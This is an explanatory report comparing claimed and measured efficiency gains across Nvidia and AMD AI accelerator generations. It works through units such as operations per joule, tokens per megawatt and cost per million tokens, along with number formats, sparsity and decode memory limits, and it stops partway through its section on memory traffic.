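# Claimed and measured efficiency gains of new AI accelerator generations, from compute per watt to energy per generated token

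## What is claimed, and in which units

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplication of large matrices. Nvidia is the leading seller of accelerators, and its chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). AMD makes competing GPUs, and Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies use accelerators to train language models and then to run the trained models for users, a stage called inference. The models process and generate text as tokens, fragments that are on average slightly shorter than an English word. Electric power limits how many accelerators a data centre can hold, so makers advertise each generation by how many more tokens it produces for the same power or money. They usually summarise the gain in a single "up to N times" figure, the headline multiplier.

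Such figures can differ widely for the same pair of machines. Between July and November 2026, several appeared comparing Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, with its predecessor, GB300 NVL72. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found nearly 2x the tokens per megawatt at moderate response speeds. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), an Nvidia announcement from August, gave up to 30x in the same unit. In November, Nvidia (2026) reported over 10x per kilowatt in an industry benchmark, and on the same day *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gave up to 2x per GPU for training. All of these figures can be correct, because they are ratios of different quantities, taken on different models at different speeds.

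### The machines

Nvidia's Hopper generation, from 2022, consists of the H100 and the H200, which has the same processor with more and faster memory. Both usually come eight to a server. Nvidia announced the next generation, Blackwell, in 2024. Its B200 also comes in eight-GPU servers, while the GB200 joins Blackwell GPUs to Nvidia's Grace processors. In the GB200 NVL72, known as a rack-scale system, 72 of these GPUs share one rack and a fast internal network called NVLink, and act as one machine.

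Blackwell Ultra (B300 and GB300) is a mid-generation upgrade to Blackwell. According to Nvidia, it has 1.5 times Blackwell's arithmetic speed in FP4, twice the speed on the attention layers, where a model relates each token to earlier ones, and up to 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU. FP4 and FP8 are number formats of 4 and 8 bits; fewer bits mean less data to move and more operations per second. Rubin is the next generation. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, according to the cloud company CoreWeave, which was the first to get one running. Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's matrix arithmetic in FP8 and FP4 at twice Blackwell's rate, and its memory bandwidth at 2.8 times Blackwell Ultra's.

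GB200 and GB300 are both Blackwell machines with 72 GPUs per rack, so "compared with Blackwell" can mean either. Some of the Rubin multipliers use the older GB200 as their baseline, and others use the newer GB300.

AMD's MI300X dates from the same years as Nvidia's Hopper chips. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) names the B200 and B300 as the main competitors of AMD's later MI355X. AMD's rack-scale systems are only now arriving, while Google's TPUs worked at rack scale even before GB200, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Comparable public measurements of TPUs are scarcer, and in August 2026 SemiAnalysis still listed TPUs among the chips due to join its benchmark later in the year.

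### How a model serves a request

When a user pastes in a long document and asks for a summary, the model first processes all the input tokens in parallel. This stage, called prefill, keeps the arithmetic units busy. For every token, the model also stores intermediate results in memory so that it does not have to recompute them when processing later tokens. This store is called the KV cache, after the two kinds of vector it holds, keys and values.

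In decode, the stage after prefill, the model generates one token, appends it to the text and runs again for the next. Each run fetches model weights and the growing KV cache from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe prefill as compute-intensive and decode as memory-intensive. Large installations often assign the two stages to separate groups of accelerators.

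Weights fetched once can serve many requests, so operators group requests into a batch and generate one token for each request at every step. The number of requests in a batch is the batch size. A larger batch yields more tokens in total, but each step takes longer, so each user waits longer for the next token. Interactivity is the speed one user sees, measured in tokens per second per user.

Throughput falls steeply as interactivity rises. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis plotted, raising interactivity about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user, cut the output of each GPU about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. A system's throughput-interactivity curve shows the best total throughput it can reach at each level of interactivity, and its operating point is the place on that curve where an operator runs it. A multiplier compares one point on each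 of two curves.

Time to first token measures how long users wait for a reply to begin, including prefill and any queueing before it. Quilici and colleagues expect most production systems for AI agents to start nine out of ten replies within a limit that varies by system, from 0.2 to 5 seconds. They doubt that waits beyond 5 to 10 seconds are suitable for live use.

Nvidia's account of SemiAnalysis' agent benchmark distinguishes two versions of interactivity. The standard version divides the output tokens by the time from the first token to the last. The end-to-end version divides them by the time from submission to the last token, so it includes the initial wait. For a reply of 444 tokens that starts after 2 seconds and then streams at 100 tokens per second, the standard figure is 100 and the end-to-end figure is 69. The difference is largest for short replies, which agents produce often.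 Nvidia's November comparison sets a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user on the end-to-end version, which is stricter than the same minimum on the standard version.

### From operations per joule to dollars per million tokens

The narrowest measure of efficiency, compute per watt, covers only the chip. It is the chip's peak compute (the most operations per second it can do in a given number format) divided by its rated power. A watt is one joule per second, so compute per watt is the same as operations per joule. For example, a hypothetical accelerator that performs 10,000 trillion operations per second at 1,000 watts does 10 trillion operations per joule.

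Tokens per joule measures output in the tokens users receive instead of in operations. It equals tokens per second per watt. Throughput per megawatt is the same ratio for a million watts, so dividing 1,000,000 by tokens per second per megawatt gives joules per token. A system that produces 100,000 tokens per second per megawatt uses 10 joules per token.

A megawatt in these claims usually means a megawatt of provisioned power, which a site reserves for a system whether or not the system draws it. Energy per token calculated from provisioned power may therefore be higher than an electricity meter would show.

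DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model that many of these tests use, makes it easy to estimate how far apart operations per joule and tokens per joule can be. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its sub-networks for each token, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. Each active parameter requires roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which makes 74 billion operations per token, or 0.0074 joules on the imaginary chip. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the model processes nine tokens for each one it generates, so the arithmetic takes about 0.07 joules per generated token.

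For Vera Rubin on this model and this shape of request, Ibarra and colleagues give 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt at 300 tokens per second per user. That is 10.4 joules per generated token, about 150 times the estimate. The estimate leaves out the attention arithmetic, and 300 tokens per second per user is an extreme speed. Even so, a gap this large means that a chip's operations per joule are a poor guide to its tokens per joule, and that tokens per joule have plenty of room to improve by more than operations per joule do.

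Nvidia published the raw readings from the November benchmark, so the same conversion is possible for both generations. The test model was Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Vera Rubin entry, still provisional, produced 41,414 tokens per second on 100.89 kilowatts, and the GB300 entry produced 2,210 tokens per second on 60 kilowatts. That is 2.4 joules per token for Vera Rubin and 27 for GB300, a ratio of 11.

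However, the Rubin entry used 32 accelerators and the GB300 entry used 48. Throughput per accelerator was about 1,294 tokens per second for Rubin and 46 for GB300, a ratio of 28. The same pair of test runs therefore supports both "11x" per kilowatt and "28x" per accelerator, and which figure matters depends on whether a buyer is short of power or chips. The ratios differ because the Rubin entry counts about 3.2 kilowatts per accelerator and the GB300 entry counts 1.25.

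Cost per million tokens, the last unit in the chain, is the hourly cost of owning and running a system divided by the millions of tokens it produces in that hour. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the hourly cost to an owner at $3.57 per Rubin GPU and $2.36 per GB300 GPU. At 1,000 tokens per second, a GPU produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens would cost $0.99 on Rubin and $0.66 on GB300. Rubin has to produce about 1.5 times as many tokens per GPU as GB300 to match its cost per token. An efficiency multiplier and a cost multiplier for the same test will therefore seldom be equal.

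### What counts as a token

All of these units involve tokens, which can be counted in different ways. The strictest count includes only generated tokens. A looser one adds the input tokens processed in prefill. The loosest also adds input tokens that the machine did not process for this request because their results were already in the KV cache from an earlier one.

The choice makes a modest difference for a short chat but a very large one for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and call tools along the way. At each step, an agent normally sends its whole accumulated history back as input. Quilici and colleagues recorded real coding sessions of this kind, in which the median request had 142,000 input tokens and the median output had 444. Nearly all of the input was history that a cache could already hold. SemiAnalysis puts the theoretical ceiling for the median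 cache-hit rate at 99.2%.

Suppose a request with these figures uses 1,000 joules. That is 2.3 joules per token if only generated tokens are counted. At a 99.2% cache hit rate, the machine also had to process 1,136 uncached input tokens, and including them lowers the figure to 0.63 joules. Including the cached input as well lowers it to 0.007 joules. The highest figure is 321 times the lowest, although the machine, the work and the electricity are the same in all three cases.

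Reloading cached tokens is much faster than recomputing them, but it still takes time. Quilici and colleagues report that, on AMD's inference software, reloading a 32,000-token history from the host computer's memory took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took roughly 2.5 seconds. The share of input that comes from the cache also depends heavily on software. A fix to the same AMD software raised the hit rate on one recorded workload from 5.6% to 96.45%.

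If two machines serve the same mix of requests, the ratio between them is the same whichever tokens are counted, since each count is a fixed multiple of the others. The choice of count does matter when comparing figures from different benchmarks. Quilici and colleagues cite 53,004 tokens per second per GPU for one configuration with a 92.4% hit rate. That throughput almost certainly includes input tokens, and it is not comparable with the 1,294 per accelerator that Rubin reached in November. The November figure is consistent with counting only generated tokens. At about 50 tokens per second each, 1,024 simultaneous requests would give some 51,600 tokens per second, somewhat more than the 41,414 in the result. Counting a history of tens of thousands of tokens with each request would have produced a far larger number.

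Even when only generated tokens count, the efficiency figure depends on which GPUs' power is included. When prefill and decode run on separate GPUs, one can divide the output by the power of all the GPUs or of the decode group alone. CoreWeave used the total in July, while SemiAnalysis' benchmark used only the decode group's power, and Ibarra and colleagues had to convert their own data before they could compare the two. With half of the GPUs on prefill, counting only decode power would make a machine look twice as efficient.

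### The headline multipliers

The claims draw on a few workloads. SemiAnalysis launched its public benchmark as InferenceMAX in October 2025 and had renamed it InferenceX by February 2026, when *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) extended it to systems including the GB300 NVL72 and MI355X. Its older tests send single requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. AgentX, added in August 2026, replays 393 recorded coding sessions, including their pauses for tool use, and varies how many run at once. MLPerf Endpoints, from the industry consortium MLCommons, also uses agent sessions, drawn from coding and office workflows.

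| Date | Multiplier | Comparison | Unit | Workload and operating point | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | up to 30x | GB200 NVL72 vs the same number of H100s | inference throughput | mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters | Nvidia |
| October 2025 | 15x | GB200 NVL72 vs H200 | cost per million tokens | DeepSeek-R1 at about 75 tokens/s per user | Nvidia |
| February 2026 | up to 50x | GB300 NVL72 vs Hopper | throughput per megawatt | InferenceX, low latency | Nvidia |
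| February 2026 | up to 35x | GB300 NVL72 vs Hopper | cost per million tokens | InferenceX, low latency | Nvidia |
| July 2026 | 10x | Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 | throughput per megawatt | DeepSeek-R1, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, about 150 tokens/s per user | CoreWeave, Nvidia |
| August 2026 | up to 30x | Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72 | throughput per megawatt | DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX at 160 tokens/s per user | Nvidia |
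| August 2026 | up to 35x | Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72 | cost per million tokens | AgentX | Koparkar |
| November 2026 | over 10x | Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72 | throughput per kilowatt | Kimi K3 on MLPerf Endpoints, at least 50 tokens/s per user end to end | Nvidia |

Some of these numbers are easy to confuse. One 35x figure compares GB300 with Hopper, and the other compares Rubin with GB300. The 15x of October 2025 is a cost figure, and Nvidia gave 10x for throughput per megawatt in the same announcement. In February, before CoreWeave's measurement, Nvidia had already forecast the 10x figure of July 2026. Nvidia's product page gives the same number for a different model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens.

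Multiplying the rows does not give a valid Hopper-to-Rubin gain either. February's 50x and August's 30x would give 1,500x, but the 50x comes from a low-latency InferenceX test and the 30x from AgentX. On AgentX, Nvidia puts GB300's gain over the H200 at up to 15x per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80x with Kimi K3.

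## Peak arithmetic per watt and the shift to narrower numbers

Makers publish the peak compute of every accelerator, so the chip's own arithmetic is the easiest part of a headline multiplier to check. From the H100 of 2022 to the Rubin GPU of 2026, peak operations per joule rose 1.2-fold or 7.7-fold, depending on the number formats compared. The smaller figure compares both chips on 16-bit numbers. The larger figure compares Rubin's advertised 4-bit peak for inference with the H100's ordinary 8-bit peak, and is still far below a headline multiplier of 30.

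### Six chips on paper

Nvidia's GPUs multiply matrices in dedicated circuits called Tensor Cores. A B200 performs 2.25 million billion operations per second (2.25 petaFLOP/s) in FP16, a 16-bit format, twice as many in FP8 and four times as many in FP4. Nvidia added support for FP8 in its Hopper generation and for FP4 in Blackwell.

The table lists dense peaks in petaFLOP/s. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication, including those by zero.

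| Chip | Compute silicon | Rated power | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | one die, about 800 mm² | 700 W | 0.99 | 1.98 | none |
| H200 | one die, about 800 mm² | 700 W | 0.99 | 1.98 | none |
| B200 | two dies, about 1,600 mm² | 1,000 W | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| B300 (as in the GB300) | two dies, about 1,600 mm² | 1,400 W | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Rubin | two dies, 336 billion transistors | 2,300 W | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |
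| AMD MI355X | eight chiplets on two base dies | 1,400 W | 2.5 | 5 | 10.1 |

Nvidia lists double these FP16 and FP8 values for the H100 because its figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the rate only when half the numbers are zero. The B200 row is for the version used in eight-GPU servers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power* lists that version at around 1,000 watts. The version in the GB200 is rated at 1,200 watts but is only 11% faster, so it does slightly fewer operations per joule. Nvidia rates the B300 at up to 1,400 watts, and AMD gives the same maximum for the MI355X.

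Rubin's power rating is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* relayed an unofficial report that Nvidia had raised it from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to stay ahead of AMD's next chip. Chu and colleagues describe both as default settings of the same hardware, with 2,300 watts giving the most performance and 1,800 the best performance per watt. The higher setting increases the whole rack's power draw by 20% and its performance by much less. Nvidia assumed 1,800 watts per GPU for one comparison in a June 2026 data sheet. It is unclear which setting the 35 petaFLOP/s peak applies to, so the next table shows both. The 1,800-watt row assumes that the chip still reaches this peak, which is probably generous.

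Dividing peak by power gives trillions of operations per joule:

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | Narrowest format | Gain over H100, FP8 | Gain over H100, narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 (FP8) | 1x | 1x |
| B200 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 (FP4) | 1.6x | 3.2x |
| B300 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 (FP4) | 1.3x | 3.8x |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 (FP4) | 2.7x | 5.4x |
| Rubin at 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 (FP4) | 3.4x | 6.9x |
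| AMD MI355X | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 (FP4) | 1.3x | 2.6x |

At FP8, Blackwell's B200 delivers 1.6 times Hopper's peak arithmetic per watt. The B300 delivers only 1.3 times, because its power rating is 40% higher than the B200's for 11% more FP8 arithmetic. When each chip uses its narrowest format, the ratios to Hopper rise to 3.2 for the B200 and 3.8 for the B300.

Peak 16-bit arithmetic per watt has hardly improved since the B200. Chu and colleagues attribute this to Nvidia's decision to widen Rubin's Tensor Cores only for FP8 and FP4. Rubin's dense FP4 peak is 3.5 times that of the GPU in the GB200 because Rubin has 224 processing units instead of 160, a clock about 25% faster, and Tensor Cores twice as wide. (The doubling in Rubin's matrix arithmetic that Ibarra and colleagues describe comes from the wider Tensor Cores alone.) The FP16 peak rose only 1.6 times, while the power rating nearly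 doubled.

Rankings between makers also depend on the format. AMD's MI355X matches Nvidia's B300 in FP8 operations per joule but performs a third fewer in FP4. At 6 bits, the MI355X runs as fast as it does in FP4, whereas Nvidia's chips run no faster than in FP8, so the MI355X has twice the B300's peak at the same power.

Most of the 2026 claims concern the step from the GB300 to Rubin. In that step, dense FP4 operations per joule rise by a factor of 1.4 at 2,300 watts and by at most 1.8 at 1,800 watts. In August, Nvidia claimed a gain of up to 30x per megawatt for the same step, but the chips' arithmetic efficiency can account for only a small part of that.

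### How a peak grows

Much of Blackwell's higher peak came from using more silicon. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, put Blackwell at about 1,600 square millimetres, twice Hopper's 800. Hopper's die was already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so Nvidia put two dies of that size in one package and linked them so that software can treat them as a single GPU. The B200 does 2.27 times the H100's FP16 arithmetic on twice the area, a gain of 14% per square millimetre, which Patel and Nishball considered less than one would expect from a new architecture.

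Using more silicon can still improve efficiency. Nvidia's first announced Blackwell model, the B100, ran the same two dies as the GB200 but slowly enough to stay within the H100's 700 watts. It delivered 77% more FP16 arithmetic than the H100 for the same power, although it did less per square millimetre. The GB200 runs the dies at much higher power, and its gain per watt over the H100 is only 47%. A buyer could therefore have got more operations per joule from Blackwell by accepting fewer operations per second from each expensive chip.

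Nvidia's own figure for the gain per unit of silicon area is much higher than 14%. At the Hot Chips conference, Blackstein (2025) reported in *RTX 5090* that Blackwell performs four times as many operations per square millimetre as Hopper, alongside a dense peak of 15 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4, Nvidia's version of FP4. That is the B300's peak. Dividing it by the H100's FP8 peak, and then by two because the area doubled, gives 3.8, so the 4x almost certainly compares 4-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. With both chips in FP8, the gain per unit of area is 1.26x.

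Nvidia also advertises the B300's 15 petaFLOP/s as 7.5 times Hopper's peak. That multiplier is the product of a factor of 2 from the second die, 1.25 from each die being faster in the same format, 2 from halving the width of the numbers, and 1.5 from changes that speed up only NVFP4. Since the rated power also doubled, peak arithmetic per watt is 3.75 times Hopper's.

Nvidia achieved that last factor by reducing performance in other formats. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that one of these was INT8, an 8-bit integer format. In Nvidia's specifications for eight-GPU servers, peak INT8 performance falls from 72 million billion operations per second with the B200 to 3 million billion with the B300. Few large language models need INT8 today, so this was probably a sensible trade, but owners running older INT8 software would have much lower peak performance.

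Many published peaks assume sparsity, which doubles the figure. Nvidia introduced the usual scheme with Ampere, the generation before Hopper. It requires two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero, so that the Tensor Core can skip them and finish in half the time. To use it, developers had to prune their models to fit this pattern and then retrain them, which Ibarra and colleagues say nobody did. Chu and colleagues say that forcing half the values to zero also reduced accuracy, especially in narrow formats.

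Nvidia has since raised the dense FP4 peak by half in the B300 while leaving the sparse peak unchanged, and AMD dropped sparsity from the MI355X's newest narrow formats to save silicon. Data sheets still list sparse figures, which can mislead. The B200's sparse FP4 peak is 9.1 times the H100's dense FP8 peak, but its dense FP8 peak is 2.3 times the H100's.

### Rubin's second peak

Nvidia lists two FP4 peaks for Rubin: 35 petaFLOP/s for "NVFP4 training", which is a dense figure, and 50 petaFLOP/s for "NVFP4 inference", which is a sparse one. The marketing claim that Rubin has five times Blackwell's compute comes from dividing the sparse 50 petaFLOP/s by the GB200's dense 10.

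The new scheme applies to activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it runs, so it doesn't require retraining the weights. Nvidia describes using it in attention, where the chip first computes a full set of scores for how strongly each token relates to earlier ones. It then compresses the scores by keeping two of every four and recording their positions. The next two steps turn only the remaining scores into proportions and use those to combine information from earlier tokens. The output is dense as usual, so the rest of the model does not need to change.

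Descriptions of which values the hardware discards have changed. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues described an engine that removes only the zeros already in the data. That would preserve accuracy, but the speed-up would depend on how many zeros a model produces. In July, Ibarra and colleagues instead described the chip as zeroing two of every four values regardless of what they are, which would make the speed-up predictable but could reduce accuracy. They objected that "throwing out half the attention scores before softmax is not obviously free", and noted that Nvidia had published no accuracy data.

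In August, Nvidia presented evidence on how sparsity affects model output. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claims that the chip skips near-zero values, that operators turn the feature on with a flag, and that most models need no changes. In Nvidia's benchmarks, scores with sparsity tracked the dense scores. Nvidia also showed two nearly identical images, one from a dense 16-bit run and one from a sparse 4-bit run, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point". These results are encouraging, but they all come from Nvidia, and long agent sessions would be a harder test for a method that drops attention scores.

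At least one advertised gain relies on sparsity. Nvidia projects that an eight-GPU Rubin server will have ten times the token throughput of an eight-GPU B200 server, but according to a footnote, the comparison uses sparse NVFP4 for Rubin and dense NVFP4 for the B200. Judging by peak compute, the switch to sparse NVFP4 accounts for at most a factor of 1.43 in the tenfold gain. CoreWeave's July measurements do not appear to use sparsity, according to Ibarra and colleagues.

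### How NVFP4 keeps 4-bit numbers usable

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible codes. In NVFP4 these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. A model's weights are mostly small fractions, nearly all of which would round to zero, so the format rescales them first. NVFP4 divides a matrix into blocks of 16 values, each with its own FP8 scale factor, and a 32-bit scale factor applies to the whole matrix. To recover a value, the Tensor Core multiplies the 4-bit number by its scale factors.

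If the largest weight in a block is 0.30, the block's scale factor is 0.05, ignoring the factor for the whole matrix, so that 0.30 becomes 6, the largest value on the grid. A weight of 0.11 becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and scales back to 0.10. A weight of 0.01 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. If the block also held a weight of 3.0, the scale factor would have to be 0.5, and the 0.11 would round to zero too. One outlier can make the rest of its block inaccurate, which is why blocks are kept small.

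MXFP4, the 4-bit format on AMD's chips, uses one scale factor for every 32 values, and that factor must be a power of two. In the first example, the nearest usable factor would be 0.0625. The largest weight would then be scaled to 4.8, rounded to 4 and decoded as 0.25 instead of 0.30. NVFP4's finer scale factors avoid this error but take slightly more storage, 4.5 bits per value instead of 4.25. Rubin can also use scale factors with a wider range, which Ibarra and colleagues expect to reduce rounding errors in some cases.

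At 4.5 bits per value, NVFP4 takes 1.8 times less memory than FP8 and about 3.5 times less than FP16. Nvidia says the loss of accuracy relative to FP8 is often less than about 1%. That is plausible for a format with such small blocks, but Nvidia is the seller, and a small average loss can include larger losses on particular tasks. A buyer who cares about the hardest tasks would have to test the model on them in both formats.

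Blackstein's slides compare number formats on the same chip, which isolates the format's effect on speed. On an RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell graphics card, the image generator FLUX.1-dev ran 1.7 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and 2.9 times as fast as in a 16-bit format. Nvidia describes the image quality as comparable. Halving the width of the numbers from FP8 to FP4 did not quite double the speed, even on a task with so much arithmetic.

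### 4-bit weights on older chips

The H100 has no FP4 circuits, but it can store weights in 4 bits and convert them to 8 bits just before multiplying. This saves as much memory as on a Blackwell chip and reduces the bytes fetched for each step, but it doesn't speed up the arithmetic. Patel and Nishball therefore treat the H100's FP4 peak as equal to its FP8 peak. They argue that the conversion barely reduces performance in practice, because moving less data saves power that the chip can use to run closer to its peak.

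The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fill 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes in FP8, leaving 10 for the KV cache. At 4.5 bits each, they fill about 39 gigabytes and leave 41, so the chip can serve far more requests at once. Software methods such as AWQ can shrink weights this way on GPUs that predate FP4, but they need a separate step to expand the weights. Newer Tensor Cores expand them as part of the multiplication.

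When a new chip running FP4 is compared with an old one running FP8, part of the measured gain is therefore available to the old chip's owner through software. Patel and Nishball make this objection to Nvidia's 30x claim of March 2024. Nvidia ran the GB200 in FP4 but its Hopper baseline in FP8, and 4-bit weights would have improved Hopper's results as well. Nvidia also ran the B200 in FP8, although that chip has FP4 circuits.

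### The first B200 result

The first public benchmark of the B200 had the same mismatch. In 2024 Nvidia entered a single B200 in MLPerf Inference v4.1, running Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In the offline test, all requests are available from the start and no user is waiting, so the chip can run at whatever batch size works best. The throughputs below come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia publishes first Blackwell B200 MLPerf results*.

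| Chip | Format | Tokens/s per GPU | Rated power | Joules per token at rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (four-GPU system) | FP8 | 2,675 | 700 W | 0.26 |
| H200 (single GPU) | FP8 | 4,488 | 700 W | 0.16 |
| B200 (single GPU) | FP4 | 11,264 | 1,000 W | 0.09 |

Nvidia's advertised "up to 4x" compares the B200 with the H100, and the gain comes to 4.2x per chip and about 2.9x per rated watt. Against the H200, the gain is 2.5x per chip and 1.8x per rated watt, because the H200's memory alone was worth up to 1.7x over the H100. Some of that 1.7x may come from the number of GPUs, since a single chip loses no time to communication. In an eight-GPU system, the H200 produced 4,016 tokens per second per GPU, and the B200's throughput is 2.8x that.

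The B200's dense FP4 peak is 4.5 times the H200's FP8 peak, but the B200 produced only 2.5 times as many tokens. Generating a token with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations. Not counting the work on input tokens, the H200 therefore used 32% of its peak and the B200 18%. Software for a new chip is usually immature, so the B200's share could probably increase as its software improved. The B200 also had only 1.7 times the H200's memory bandwidth, which left it with less bandwidth for each operation at peak.

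If FP4 gave the same 1.7x gain here as it did for the image generator, everything else about the chip contributed the remaining factor of about 1.45 in the 2.5x. That is almost exactly the increase in rated power, so nearly all of the B200's first measured gain in tokens per joule over the H200 would have come from using 4-bit numbers. This is a rough estimate because the 1.7x comes from a different model and a consumer card, and the true split could easily be somewhat different.

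### Training as a check on the arithmetic

Training tests raw arithmetic better than generating text does because, as in prefill, each weight fetched from memory serves many tokens. MLPerf's training benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. In version 6.1, from November 2026, Nvidia (2026) compared Rubin with GB300 systems at equal numbers of GPUs. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, where training took 4.14 minutes on 1,024 Rubin GPUs and 8.03 minutes on the same number of GPUs in GB300 systems.

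The table compares each gain with the increase in rated power, which is 1.64x if Rubin runs at 2,300 watts and 1.29x if it runs at 1,800 watts.

| Gain per GPU | Benchmarks | Gain per rated watt at 2,300 W | Gain per rated watt at 1,800 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1.2x | 1.6x |
| 1.6x | gpt-oss 20B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0x | 1.2x |
| 1.5x | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning, FLUX.1 | 0.9x | 1.2x |
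| 1.4x | Qwen3.5 397B reinforcement learning, DLRMv4 | 0.9x | 1.1x |

All seven gains are smaller than Rubin's increase in dense peak throughput over the B300, which is 2.3x for FP4 and 3.5x for FP8. Per rated watt, six of the seven results range from a small loss to a gain of about a quarter. Rated power only approximates what the chips drew in these runs, and the software is still new. Nvidia has already cut Rubin's times on three of the benchmarks with a newer version. Even so, Rubin's measured lead over its predecessor is modest where arithmetic matters most.

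Nvidia also projects that Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters using a quarter of the GPUs that GB200 systems would need. In the previous round, GB300 systems were up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. If the best measured gains of both rounds applied to the same model, Rubin would be 3.2 times as fast as the GB200, which is fairly close to the projection. However, the model in the projection is far larger than any in the benchmark, and the fourfold gain may depend on that size.

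### The same pattern across generations and makers

Nvidia was claiming 30x gains before Blackwell, and it still advertises up to 30x higher inference performance for the H100 than for the A100, its Ampere chip. It projected that figure for a 530-billion-parameter chatbot reading 128 tokens and writing 20. Chip for chip, the H100's Tensor Cores are up to six times as fast as the A100's, partly because they can use a narrower number format. According to Nvidia's breakdown, each processing unit is twice as fast when both chips use the same format and four times as fast when the H100 uses FP8 and the A100 uses 16-bit numbers, so without the change of format the chip-level gain would have been up to 3x.

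AMD's figures have the same structure. At the launch of the MI350 series, AMD claimed up to a fourfold gain over the previous generation and 35 times faster inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*. The fourfold figure compares different number formats. In its architecture paper, AMD divides the MI355X's 10 petaFLOP/s in FP4 or FP6 by the older MI325X's 2.61 in FP8 to get 3.85x. In the formats both chips share, the peak almost doubles. The 35x is about nine times the mixed-format ratio, so most of it must come from something other than peak arithmetic.

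Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin at 2,300 watts, operations per joule rose by an average of 5% a year in FP16, 28% in FP8 and 52% when each chip uses its narrowest dense format. Counting Rubin's sparse peak raises the last rate to 67%. Anyone extrapolating a trend in hardware efficiency has to choose among these rates. The two fastest include gains from narrower formats that are hard to repeat, because the industry has already gone from 16 bits to 8 to 4, and another halving would leave four possible values per number.

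Rubin does have a mode for weights narrower than 4 bits. Ibarra and colleagues explain that it stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values, with one table for each block of 512 weights. Model designers can choose the eight values to suit each block. Each weight takes 3.125 bits, including its share of the table. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 1,094 gigabytes in this form, against 1,488 in MXFP4, and would fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six. The multiplication still runs in FP8, at half of Rubin's dense FP4 rate, but the mode moves fewer bytes, which can help in decode at small batch sizes.

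## Why memory traffic sets the energy of a generated token

An accelerator generating text spends most of its time fetching data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips beside the processor, so arithmetic per watt explains little of the headline efficiency gains. The number of requests that share each fetch often affects tokens per joule more than the chip's generation does. A short formula shows how this sharing affects efficiency and why the B200 can be 1.2 or 3.2 times as efficient as the H200 on the same model.

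### The time of one decode step

In one decode step, the chip reads the weights once and the KV cache of every request in the batch, and performs about two operations per active parameter for each request. Memory reads and arithmetic overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

step time = the larger of (W + B × K) / M and (2 × P × B) / C

W is the size of the weights in bytes, B the batch size, K the size of one request's KV cache, M the memory bandwidth, P the number of active parameters and C the peak compute. If the first term is larger, decode is memory-bound. If the second is larger, it is compute-bound. Each step produces B tokens, so:

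tokens per joule = B / (power × step time)

A dense model with 70 billion parameters uses all of them for every token. In FP8, its weights take up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. It lists eight B200s with 1,440 gigabytes and 64 terabytes per second, or 180 gigabytes and 8 terabytes per second each. Peak dense FP8 throughput is 1.98 petaFLOP/s at 700 watts for the H200 and 4.5 petaFLOP/s at 1,000 watts for the B200.

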